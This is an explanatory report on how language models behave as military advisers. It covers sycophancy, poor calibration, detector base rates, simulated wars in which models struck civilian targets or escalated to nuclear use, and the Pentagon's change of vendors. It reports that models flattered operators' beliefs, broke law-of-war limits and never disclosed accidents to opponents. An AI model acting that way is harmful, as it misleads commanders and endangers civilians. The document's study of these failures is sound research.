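Newer models still vary in what they include from one draft to the next. Another of Opus 5's three briefs on the Cuba crisis, written from the same documents and instructions, named all seven governments. One case can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that an omission can depend on which draft the officer receives.

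### Agreement with the person who asks

Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers. If raters prefer answers that match their own views, the training rewards agreement and produces sycophancy. In a military setting, sycophancy is hard to distinguish from proper obedience because a prompt may state a commander's decisions and factual beliefs in equally firm language. For example, a staff should plan around a commander's decision to protect the port but test the commander's belief that site B holds a launcher.

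A sycophantic model could reinforce an operator's mistake. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down a climbing Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a descending F-14. Suppose an officer had asked a model, "An F-14 is descending towards us. How long until it can fire?" A useful model would question whether the aircraft was an F-14 and whether it was descending, while a sycophantic one would just calculate the time.

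Writing down their own answer before seeing the advice, as the West Point cadets did, can help people judge it independently. Typing that answer into the prompt could undo the benefit, because a model that agrees may only be repeating what it was told. The risk grows if a junior officer passes the model's response to a commander as a second opinion.

User feedback could make a system more likely to agree with its users over time. The Brazilian software saves answers that users liked as examples for later answers, and turns comments on disliked answers into standing rules. Dantas and colleagues describe a harmless case, in which a reviewer asked for numbered lists and got them. But if analysts approve answers that confirm their assessments, the same mechanism could lead the system to keep confirming them.

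### Confidence that doesn't track accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about nine in ten of the answers it calls 90 percent certain should be correct. But a model generates phrases such as "almost certainly" the same way it generates the rest of its text, so they may reflect how analysts usually write rather than how strong the evidence is.

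Models can also leave out the uncertainty that their sources express. In one of the fictional crises by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, the intelligence summary attributed an action to Iranian proxies with moderate confidence, and briefs lost points for presenting this as fact. In the known-facts section of the briefs, models made the mistakes on the checklist 44 percent of the time.

That figure may be too high. In a sample checked for the most serious mistakes, the grading model found the mistake in 45 percent of cases, while a majority of human planners found it in about 9 percent. The sample had only 22 cases, and the team later corrected some confusing items. The count of omissions is more reliable because the grading model and the planners agreed more closely on what a brief should include.

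Operators can test a model's confidence by asking the same question several times. Shrivastava and colleagues note that other researchers have found that inconsistent answers can be a sign of hallucination. If a model ranks site B first in five of ten attempts and site E first in the other five, the operator has reason to doubt the ranking. But repeating the question doesn't expose errors in the source data. If the file wrongly lists a launcher at site B, the model may repeat the error in all ten attempts.

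### Why a 95 percent detector can be wrong most of the time

Even a correct accuracy figure can mislead, because it doesn't show how rare real targets are. Suppose software examines 10,000 objects, 100 of which are real targets, and correctly classifies 95 percent of the targets and 95 percent of the other objects. It flags 95 real targets, but also 5 percent of the 9,900 other objects, or 495. Only 95 of its 590 flags, or 16 percent, are correct.

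An independent second source improves this a lot. The table assumes that each additional source is also right 95 percent of the time and that staff keep only the objects that every source supports.

| Evidence | Real targets left | False targets left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Second independent source agrees | 90 | 25 | 78% |
| Third independent source agrees | 86 | 1 | 99% |

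Before any check, the odds that an object is a target are 1 to 99. The detector flags 95 percent of real targets and 5 percent of other objects, so a flag multiplies the odds by 19, to 19 to 99, or a 16 percent probability. If a second source is equally accurate and its errors are independent, its flag multiplies the odds by 19 again, to 361 to 99, or 78 percent. But requiring both sources to agree misses about ten of every 100 real targets instead of five.

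Checking one source against another only works if they make different mistakes. A good decoy can fool both a drone camera and a satellite. If the second source removes only half of the false targets, about 248 false targets remain, and the share of targets that are real rises to just 27 percent. An intercepted radio message from a launcher crew would be a better check on site B than another picture of it, unless the enemy had faked the message too.

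A model's fluent written rationale usually adds no evidence beyond the record it is based on. A model that reads "launcher, site B" in a record can explain why the site is dangerous whether or not the record is right. If it writes equally convincing rationales for real and false targets, the share of targets that are real stays at 16 percent. The rationale helps only when it leads the operator to new evidence, such as a separate report that someone can open.

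Tests of written reasoning give mixed results. In the Brazilian pilot, the smallest model answered seven of ten questions correctly when it gave only a letter, and five when it also had to justify its choice. Dantas and colleagues suggest that an early error in the justification led the model to a matching wrong answer. However, the two runs also used different temperature settings, and a difference of two questions is small. The two larger models scored eight either way. Li and colleagues found that a reasoning mode improved compliance with the law of war by an average of 3.8 percentage points across five models. Reasoning can therefore improve an answer somewhat, but it uses the same information, so it can't reveal a fault in the record.

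The 1 percent rate of real targets in this example suits a wide-area search, where most objects are ordinary vehicles and buildings. Real targets should be much more common on a list that staff have already vetted. If they made up 20 percent of the objects, 83 percent of the same detector's flags would be correct. Wood and colleagues warn that false positives in systems that nominate targets could lead to mistaken and possibly illegal strikes. To judge that risk, an operator needs to know both how accurate the tool is and how common real targets are at that stage.

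### Strikes on civilian targets in a simulated war

Most of the errors described so far are factual. A model may also identify a target correctly and recommend striking it anyway. Drinkall tested this in 90 simulated wars, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each war, set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, one model played all six countries over 14 turns. On each turn, every country chose three actions from a list of 30, which included five strikes on military targets, five on civilian targets and five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations.

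| Measure | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | 66.7% | About a third | 16.7% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

Deliberately attacking a civilian object breaks the legal principle of distinction, so Drinkall treats any such strike as crossing a red line. Strikes on dual-use targets can be lawful, depending on the expected military advantage and civilian harm. The differences between models on dual-use strikes were too small to be statistically clear, and most differences between regions were also unclear.

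Two further measures estimate how much civilian harm a model tolerates. Each civilian or dual-use target has a casualty value based on three past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The measures are the average and highest values of the targets a model chose to strike in each simulation. A model that struck a bridge (5), a power station (10) and a hospital (210) would have an average of 75 and a maximum of 210. Across all models, the average value rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

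The models sometimes chose clearly unlawful strikes, but less often than the percentages suggest. Six countries each took three actions per turn for 14 turns, which makes 252 choices per simulation, so Llama's 3.47 civilian strikes were about 1.4 percent of its choices and Gemini's 0.90 were about 0.4 percent. Half of the actions on the list were strikes, which may have encouraged violence, as Drinkall acknowledges. The rise over time could partly reflect a worsening war, since the model also played the enemies. No humans took the same test, and all three models are now old.

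An operator would also spot many of these errors more easily than the others in this section. A recommendation to strike a "civilian hospital" stands out, even in a long list. At Minab, however, the record listed the school as a military facility, so a model that always refused to recommend strikes on schools could still have recommended striking it.

Li and colleagues tested models on scenarios in which they had to recognise the legal limits for themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, but still broke an applicable limit about 8 percent of the time. Models that identified fewer of the limits also broke more of them, so many of these violations probably occurred because the models had missed the limits.

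### Are the tested versions the ones in use?

"Claude" and "GPT" are families of models, so knowing which family a system uses isn't enough to match it with a test score. Drinkall lists GPT-4o as having received clearance for classified use in January 2025, which makes it the closest match between his experiment and a military network. But he tested the public version and makes no claim about versions adapted for military use.

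Adapting a model can make it better or worse. In *SALUTE*, a military model outscored a general-purpose model on all eight types of task. Compression, which stores a model's internal numbers less precisely so that it fits on smaller computers, can make a model worse. Li and colleagues compressed three small models from 16 bits per number to 4.

| Model | Legal compliance at 16 bits | Legal compliance at 4 bits |
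|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 7.5% |

Frontier models are far larger and may withstand compression better. Still, a unit that runs a compressed model on a vehicle or ship can't rely on the full version's score.

The surrounding software also affects the output, even when the model is identical. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues gave each model every document in the pack, but the model in the port example never received the decoy report. It could not have mentioned that report, however well it scored on a public test.

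## Does the advice change with the vendor, or with a deadline?

Models from different vendors give different advice about the same crisis, but no vendor's models are consistently the most cautious across tests. Two models from the same vendor can differ as much as models from different vendors. There is less evidence about deadlines, and most of it comes from one simulation, in which one of three models became far more aggressive when the game had a fixed end.

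That simulation comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

The two states loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha has more warheads and better technology, while State Beta has the larger army and a leader described in his profile as unpredictable. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

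On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a signal and an action. The signal announced what the model would do, and the action was what it did. The two could differ, so a model could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time, and neither saw the other's choice until the turn was over.

Models picked their actions from a list of 30. Payne numbered the options for his analysis, but the models saw only the descriptions.

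| Value | Kind of action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions | Propose a ceasefire |
| 0 | Return to pre-crisis positions | |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven diplomatic, economic and conventional moves | Recall the ambassador; launch a full assault |
| 125 to 350 | Four nuclear signals and threats | Move tactical nuclear weapons forward |
| 450 to 725 | Three levels of nuclear strike | Hit one military target with a tactical weapon |
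| 850 and 950 | Two threats of strategic attack | Target major cities and demand surrender |
| 1000 | Strategic nuclear war | Attack the capital and population centres |

The rules favoured escalation. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a five-point lead won the game outright.

Payne also added accidents. When a model chose an action at 125 or above, the software had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident was told it was one. Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts invited models to consider telling their opponent, but none did, and they tended to interpret the other side's accidents as deliberate aggression.

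### How the three models differed

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games with "tactical use" (450 or above) | 64% | 86% | 79% |
| Games at 850 or above | 36% | 64% | 29% |
| Games that reached 1000 | 14% | 0% | 7% |
| Actions that matched the signal | 75% | 72% | 50% |
| Average bias in forecasting the opponent | 43 points too mild | 6 points too aggressive | 55 points too aggressive |

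Each model's percentage for tactical nuclear use is based on only 14 appearances, with a game against itself counted as two. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 12 appearances and GPT-5.2 in nine, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The label is also imprecise, because a model that jumped straight to the option at 850 or 950 counts as having passed the threshold for use, even though both options are threats. Payne reports three such threats in games where nobody had yet fired a nuclear weapon.

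The forecasts may matter more to an operator, since staffs often want to know what an opponent will do next. GPT-5.2's forecasts tended to underestimate aggression and Gemini's to overestimate it, while Claude's had almost no overall bias. But the models faced different opponents, so some of the difference may come from how predictable each opponent was.

No model chose a concession in roughly 650 moves. The mildest action any model took was to return to pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming", and suggests that training may have made models unable to give way, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation for at least part of it is that a concession would normally lose ground under the scoring rules, and in several scenarios the models were told that backing down would bring defections or defeat. People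 playing by these rules might avoid concessions too, but Payne had no human players to compare the models with.

### With and without a deadline

Nine games had no deadline beyond a general limit of 40 turns. The other 12 ended after 12, 15 or 20 turns, depending on the scenario, and whoever held more territory at that point won.

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2: median of its highest action in each game | 175 | 900 |
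| GPT-5.2: average action | 78 | 200 |
| GPT-5.2: wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Claude: median of its highest action in each game | About 850 | About 850 |
| Claude: average action | 187 | 198 |
| Claude: wins against other models | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| Gemini: average action | 183 | 180 |
| Gemini: wins against other models | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Only GPT-5.2 clearly behaved differently under a deadline. Claude's win rate fell from 100 to 33 percent even though Claude played much as before, largely because GPT-5.2 had stopped holding back. Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three games without a deadline and lost all three games with a deadline. The drop in Claude's win rate is therefore poor evidence that its own advice would change under a deadline.

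GPT-5.2's written reasons mention the deadline. In a game over mining rights, it was behind on the last turn and wrote that there was "no future turn to recover". It then used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. In another game, over its government's survival, it held back for 18 turns, then chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes on turn 19 of 20.

A model's stated reasons don't prove why it made a choice. The second game is still useful because the scenario text stayed the same as the deadline approached. But GPT-5.2 was also losing by then, so the time left was not the only thing that had changed.

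### Was it really the deadline?

Payne concedes that he can't fully isolate the effect of time, because he built the deadlines into particular scenarios instead of assigning them separately. The scenarios differ in much more than timing. Those without a deadline were about keeping allies and about rising and declining powers. In one deadline scenario, both models were told that the enemy was preparing a massive nuclear strike and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they were warned that defeat meant the end of the nation's independence, so all options had to be considered. Statements like these might lead a model to escalate even without a deadline. Half of the deadline games ended more than two turns before the deadline.

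The mining scenario is a fairer test, since nobody's survival was at stake. GPT-5.2's highest actions in its two games there were 450 and 725, and it never went above 450 in any game without a deadline. This supports Payne's reading, but there were only two games, and the scenario also introduced a winner-takes-all prize.

Payne's appendix contains one closer comparison. In early rounds of the scenario about an imminent nuclear strike, played without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 tended to de-escalate even though, according to the scenario text, survival depended on striking first. It escalated when the deadline was enforced. Payne gives no counts for the early rounds, so it is hard to know how strong this evidence is.

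The win rates are also uncertain because they come from so few games. GPT-5.2 won 0 of 4 games without a deadline and 6 of 8 with one. If deadlines made no difference, a split that lopsided would still turn up about 6 percent of the time, and the same is true of Claude's record. The two records aren't independent evidence, because three of GPT-5.2's deadline wins were against Claude. GPT-5.2's mix of opponents also changed, from mostly Claude in the games without a deadline (three of four) to mostly Gemini in the games with one (five of eight).

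GPT-5.2's escalation is harder to attribute to chance. It reached 450 or more in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with a deadline.

GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times through an accident imposed by the software. It had chosen 950 in one game and 725 in the other. Payne says this in his main text, but in some footnotes he still describes GPT-5.2 as choosing all-out nuclear war. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, and it did so once, by the fourth turn of a game.

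But the accidents don't account for the rise in GPT-5.2's typical peak. The ranges Payne gives for each scenario imply the highest action in each of the eight deadline games. Replacing the two accidental 1000s with the actions GPT-5.2 chose lowers the median peak from 900 to about 790, still far above 175. Other accidents may have raised some of the remaining peaks.

The model versions also limit the result. The Claude model dates from May 2025, while Payne lists GPT-5.2 as OpenAI's latest at the time, so the tournament's models differed in age as well as vendor. Newer models have since replaced all three.

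### Critics and a partial replication

A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticizes the accident rule because accidents could only make a move more aggressive, and Payne's totals mix them with the models' own choices. The post adds that even the most aggressive model took actions at 450 or above in at most 11 percent of its moves.

That figure is compatible with Payne's headline result that 95 percent of games reached that level. An average game had about 16 turns and two players, or 31 moves, and a single move at 450 was enough for the whole game to count. "95 percent of games" therefore makes nuclear use sound much more frequent than it was.

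The post also criticises New Scientist for a headline saying that AIs "can't stop recommending nuclear strikes". The word "recommending" is also misleading because the models in these games played leaders, not advisers. Each leader had a personality and a reputation, and made the final decisions.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that games between models show how models behave, not how people behave in a nuclear crisis. That is a fair warning to historians and strategists, but the games are still relevant to an operator who is about to read a model's advice and wants to know about the model.

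Panda and Reddie's explanation for the escalation is more relevant here. They argue that models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, most of which concerns threats and resolve. Much less of it explains how to back down or live with a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. The explanation is plausible, but Panda and Reddie don't test it, and it doesn't account for why a deadline changed GPT-5.2 so much more than the other two models, which presumably learned from much of the same literature.

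The nearest thing to a replication produced a different result. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a wargame they ran with AI players, in which two nuclear-armed states faced a crisis over a disputed border. Both work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. They tried three versions:

1. The players set their own aims. They avoided war, though they staged some nuclear demonstrations.
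2. One side, Red, received additional tactical nuclear weapons. The players again found a way out, this time without demonstrations.
3. Red received an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms. Nuclear weapons were then used.

League and Dawson suspect that escalation comes more from a game's goals than from the models. They ran each version only a few times and don't name the models. Their players could write any move instead of picking from a list. They say they can't tell which of these differences mattered, so their result doesn't refute Payne's.

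It does suggest another reading of his deadline games. A scenario with the instruction "hold more territory by turn 15 or lose everything" sets a time limit, but it also gives the model a very clear goal. If League and Dawson are right about goals, some of the apparent effect of time pressure could come from telling the model exactly what counts as winning. Their proposed follow-up would run one fixed model a few hundred times, varying the goals and the format of the moves but not the deadline.

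### The same questions for every model

Games make it hard to compare vendors because each model's behaviour depends on its opponent's. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at CSIS and Scale AI, avoids this problem by giving every model the same questions. Experts wrote 400 short scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, with two or three possible responses to each. In an escalation scenario with three responses, for example, a state might hold back, threaten force or use it. Varying the countries named in the scenarios produced 66,473 questions.

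The benchmark measures what a model tends to prefer and has no answer key. Jensen and colleagues stress that foreign policy rarely has one correct answer. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), an expanded version, added DeepSeek V3, which was also in the more escalatory group.

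The two Llama models came from the same vendor and generation and differed mainly in size. Yet according to CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, the smaller model leaned towards escalation and the larger one towards reducing conflict. A headquarters that switched to the smaller model for speed could therefore get more aggressive advice without changing vendors.

The advice also depended on which country was asking. All the models had some country bias, and CSIS reports that they recommended more escalatory responses for the United States, Britain and France than for China or Russia. American staff could have received more aggressive advice than Chinese staff who described the same situation. The models are now old. The team has kept most of the questions private so that vendors can't train on them, so outsiders can't repeat the full test on newer models.

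A more recent experiment, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), gave nine models the same scenario, a fictional contest between two states, Alpha and Beta. The model advises Alpha, which has armed its nuclear weapons. Beta has none and can't retaliate. Nine rounds have been played, and the model has to recommend a move for the tenth and last. Touchent ran every condition 30 times.

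In one version, Alpha is already winning easily, so a nuclear strike is unnecessary. With an English prompt, GPT-5.2 still recommended a nuclear strike every time, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Three other models, from Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, also recommended one every time.

Models from the same vendor differed almost as much. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93 percent of runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 33 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 in none.

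The prompt encourages aggressive answers, since it says that Alpha's leaders expect to win and doesn't mention civilians. Touchent also presented the task as an academic game, because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The rates therefore can't be used to predict what a model would say about a real strike. They are more useful for comparing models, and the comparison doesn't match Payne's.

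| Test | What it counted | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Escalatory recommendations | GPT-4o: fewer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: fewer | Gemini 1.5 Pro: more |
| Drinkall | Civilian strikes per simulated war | GPT-4o: 1.50 | Not tested | Gemini 2.5: 0.90 |
| Payne | Games with an action at 450 or above | GPT-5.2: 64% | Claude Sonnet 4: 86% | Gemini 3 Flash: 79% |
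| Touchent, English prompt, already winning | Runs that recommended a nuclear launch | GPT-5.2: 100% | Opus 4.6: 0%; Haiku 4.5: 7%; Sonnet 4.6: 40% | Pro 3.1: 53%; Flash 3: 79% |

Google's model looks worse than OpenAI's in the first test and better in the second. Anthropic's model has the highest rate in Payne's games, while its models have the lowest rates in Touchent's. The tests used different versions and counted different things, so the results don't contradict one another. But a commander who picked a "restrained" vendor based on any one test could get less restrained advice than expected from the next release, or on a different kind of question.

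In the last two tests, GPT-5.2 was the most restrained model in Payne's games without a deadline but among the most aggressive in Touchent's. One possible reason is that Touchent always asks about the final round, when there is no later chance to win. That would fit Payne's finding, but every run was set in that round, so the experiment can't show whether the timing mattered. The lack of retaliation could explain the result just as well.

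### Have the 2024 findings held up?

Two studies from 2024 started much of this debate. Rivera and colleagues, in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put several models into simplified conflicts and found that they tended to escalate. Lamparth and colleagues, in *Human vs. Machine*, compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. As Payne summarises it, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. They also failed to play different kinds of opponent in meaningfully different ways. Touchent quotes a milder line from the study, that the models' responses "can be more aggressive".

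Later studies have repeated the finding about framing. GPT-5.2 behaved differently in different types of scenario, League and Dawson's players behaved differently when one of them received a goal, and the advice in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark depended on which country was named.

Touchent provides the most striking example. In the version where Alpha is already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 percent of runs. Adding an instruction to think and write all its analysis in English, the prompt's language, raised the rate to 93 percent. When the instruction specified Japanese instead, the rate was 37 percent. Neither instruction contained anything about war, risk or urgency.

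The finding that models escalate has held up less well as a general rule. Payne's games support it, but League and Dawson's first two versions don't, and in Touchent's experiment the frequency of escalation ranged from never to always, depending on the model. The comparison with human experts most needs repeating, since none of these later studies gave people the same test. Without it, we can't tell whether a model that escalates in 40 percent of runs is more reckless than the staff it would advise.

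### "Decide in ten minutes"

An operator is unlikely to ask a model whether to start a nuclear war, but adding a sentence about time to the same facts could still change the model's advice.

In the port example, an officer might type "Which launcher sites should we strike first?" or the same question followed by "Decide in ten minutes." The added sentence may change the answer because it changes the text the model is responding to, but it doesn't make the model run faster. Separately, the people who set up the system might switch to a faster setting or a smaller model to save time, which could also change the answer.

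Payne's deadlines limited how long the contest would last, not how long a model could think, and the side that was behind when time ran out lost. A launcher that will drive away in ten minutes creates a similar deadline, because the chance to hit it then disappears. But a commander who only wants an answer before a ten o'clock briefing loses nothing if the strike happens at eleven. "Decide in ten minutes" fits both cases, so a model has to guess which one applies unless it is told.

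A deadline should change some of the advice. If a drone needs 20 minutes to reach site B and the officer has only ten, the model should stop suggesting that the officer send one. But the deadline doesn't strengthen the evidence about site B. It would be a serious fault if the model dropped its warning about decoys, or called the site a confirmed launcher, because the prompt sounded urgent. The officer would have trouble noticing, since they would normally see only the answer to the urgent prompt.

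None of these studies directly tests the effect of a deadline. Payne changed the scenario along with the deadline and had his models act as leaders. Touchent's models were advisers, but always in the final round. League and Dawson varied the weapons and the goal. A direct test would give a model the same file many times, with and without the sentence about time. It would also need a third version with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, because Shrivastava and colleagues found that rewording alone can alter a model's advice. The instruction about English shows how large such an effect can be. Thirty runs of each version, the number Touchent used, would reveal a very large change, but detecting a rise from 40 to 50 percent in the share of answers that recommend a strike would take several hundred runs of each.

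## What are the risks of relying on models from several vendors?

Using several vendors protects a force against losing any one of them, but it also gives operators answers that rest on different assumptions. When a prompt doesn't specify facts, default values, thresholds for risk and proof, or limits on what the model will do, each model fills in its own. These assumptions probably explain part of why models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude give different advice in a crisis. A second vendor's model is also a weaker check on the first than it seems, because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

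### Where a model's assumptions come from

The vendor sets some of a model's assumptions in training. Two models whose training data ends a year apart could give different answers about whether an army owns a certain launcher, and those answers might not include a date.

The human ratings that can make a model sycophantic also shape its wording. If one company's raters preferred short, decisive answers and another's preferred caveats, the first model might write "likely threat" and the second "possible threat, unconfirmed" about the same record. Some vendors also train the model on written principles for its behaviour, but even a clear principle may not settle the answer. A rule to avoid harm to people could make a model slower to call a truck a threat, to protect the driver, or quicker, to protect nearby troops.

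A vendor's usage policy, which sets out what its model may be used for, can also shape the answer. The vendor may train the model to refuse some requests, filter them out with other software, or rely on the contract alone. The operator could therefore get a refusal, a vaguer answer or no sign of a limit. Terms differ between vendors. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts exclude mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Google reportedly agreed to allow use for "any lawful government purpose" on classified servers, according to Axios, which cited The Information.

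Whoever builds the tool, often a contractor such as Palantir, adds the remaining assumptions through hidden standing instructions and the data and software that the model can access. Military units now help build some tools. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a Pentagon task force that works alongside soldiers to build AI agents, programs that carry out several steps of a job. The team built one in a tent at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, and says the agent cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15.

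Local tools suit local work, but they give two units that use the same vendor's model one more reason to get different answers.

### From one model to eight companies

The Pentagon had contracts with several vendors well before operators on classified networks had several models to choose from. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reports that it made awards to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. But Anthropic had reached classified networks first, and CSIS writes that Claude powered Maven's language-model features from then on. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, later said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor". He explained that he couldn't simply turn on other models, because fitting each one into a classified system takes a lot of work.

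That dependence became an urgent problem in February 2026, when the dispute over contract terms led the government to order Claude's removal. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, SpaceX and Reflection AI. It later added Oracle, according to Financial Express. The agreements cover networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which carry some of the military's most sensitive information.

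Having eight vendors does not mean having eight independent models, because Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle run cloud services that can host other companies' models. Axios reported that Amazon's customers would soon be able to use OpenAI's models. Staff who consulted the same OpenAI model through two clouds would be exposed to that model's errors both times.

GenAI.mil is a separate platform for unclassified work. Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026) reports that the Pentagon unveiled it in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was available first, and xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined on 31 August 2026. Officials had planned to add Claude too, but the dispute interrupted that plan. The three models are cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified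 data. The Pentagon describes the military ChatGPT as a tool for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. An officer's good experience with ChatGPT on GenAI.mil is therefore limited evidence of how well a model will perform in Maven, where the data and instructions are different.

### Which model serves Maven now?

No single model seems to have replaced Claude in Maven. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in October that the Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models (ones customers can download and run) such as Nvidia's Nemotron. The people who build AI applications choose which model to use, according to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026).

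Sankar was describing the whole department, but Michael spoke about Maven. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. OpenAI's and xAI's models are therefore very probably available in Maven. No public source says which model does which job there or how much of the work each one does.

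Accounts also differ on when Claude left.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 10 September | Michael | About 90% of classified work has moved off Claude, and all Maven work moved "months ago" |
| Late September | Several people who spoke to the BBC | Claude is still in use, including in operations against Iran, and is embedded in Maven |
| 5 October | A Pentagon official | The department has stopped using Anthropic's products |
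| 11 October | Sankar | Claude has been replaced, with no operational impact |
| 20 November | Michael | The Pentagon doesn't use Claude for "war activities" |

The BBC's account appears in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Both it and Michael's account could be true if Palantir had moved Maven's main functions off Claude while some units' own tools still relied on it, but nobody has confirmed this. The November statement, from Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), is also narrower than the October one. When an interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he ruled out only certain kinds of use.

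Someone investigating a strike from September 2026 could not tell from the name "Maven" alone which model was used. The log would have to record the model and its version as well as the platform.

### Two headquarters and one word

Suppose two headquarters share responsibility for the area around a port. The northern one uses model A and the southern one uses model B. Each asks its model whether certain vehicles are "likely" threats, but nobody has defined "likely". In effect, model A uses the word when the probability of a threat is above 50 percent. Model B has hidden instructions to flag anything that could endanger friendly troops, so it uses the word from about 20 percent upwards.

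| Vehicle | Real chance that it is a threat | What the model reports |
|---|---|---|
| North 1 | 60% | Likely threat |
| North 2 | 45% | Not a likely threat |
| South 1 | 25% | Likely threat |

A third staff merges the answers for the commander. Its list shows North 1 and South 1 as equals and leaves out North 2, although North 2 is almost twice as likely to be a threat as South 1. If the commander struck ten vehicles like North 1, about four would be harmless, compared with seven or eight out of ten like South 1. Each model's label is consistent with its assumptions, and the error arises only when the staff treats the two labels as the same measurement.

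The same mismatch can look like a disagreement about facts. A vehicle with a 40 percent chance of being a threat drives from north to south, and its label changes from "not a likely threat" to "likely threat" only because a different model labels it there. The third staff may send a drone to find out what changed about the vehicle.

Short summaries make it harder to notice that "likely" can mean different things in the output of different headquarters' models. One source told the BBC that officials often used Maven's technology to write one-page briefs for their superiors. A one-page brief probably has no room to explain what the word means in each model's output.

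### When the model changes and the screen doesn't

A single headquarters can have the same problem over time. Suppose it tracks 200 vehicles a day, of which 40 have a more than 50 percent chance of being threats and another 35 have a 20 to 50 percent chance. If a contractor replaces model A with model B, the daily count of "likely threats" jumps from 40 to 75, which looks to the commander like an enemy build-up. Switching from B to A could be more dangerous, because the drop would look like a withdrawal, and staff have less reason to investigate good news.

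Replacing a model doesn't remove its earlier answers. If staff saved them to Maven's database, a record that one model labelled "likely" in spring may still be there in autumn for another model to read, with no note of the threshold used for "likely".

Changes like these may become frequent. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the department went from one frontier vendor to eight on its most highly classified networks without expanding its evaluation staff or facilities to match. Older military AI did one job and stayed fixed, so testing it once could be enough, but generative models "change constantly". Waiting a year to test a model would leave operators with one that competitors had overtaken,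 but 30 days is little time to find out how a new model behaves in every tool that units have built on the old one.

Sankar's claim that replacing Claude had no operational impact is hard to assess. Palantir sells the platform, and neither it nor the Pentagon has published a comparison of the old and new models on the same cases. Another model might respond differently to Maven prompts that staff had adjusted to work well with Claude. Lauren Kahn of CSET, who co-wrote the West Point study, told the BBC that the slow removal showed that such systems are "not just plug and play".

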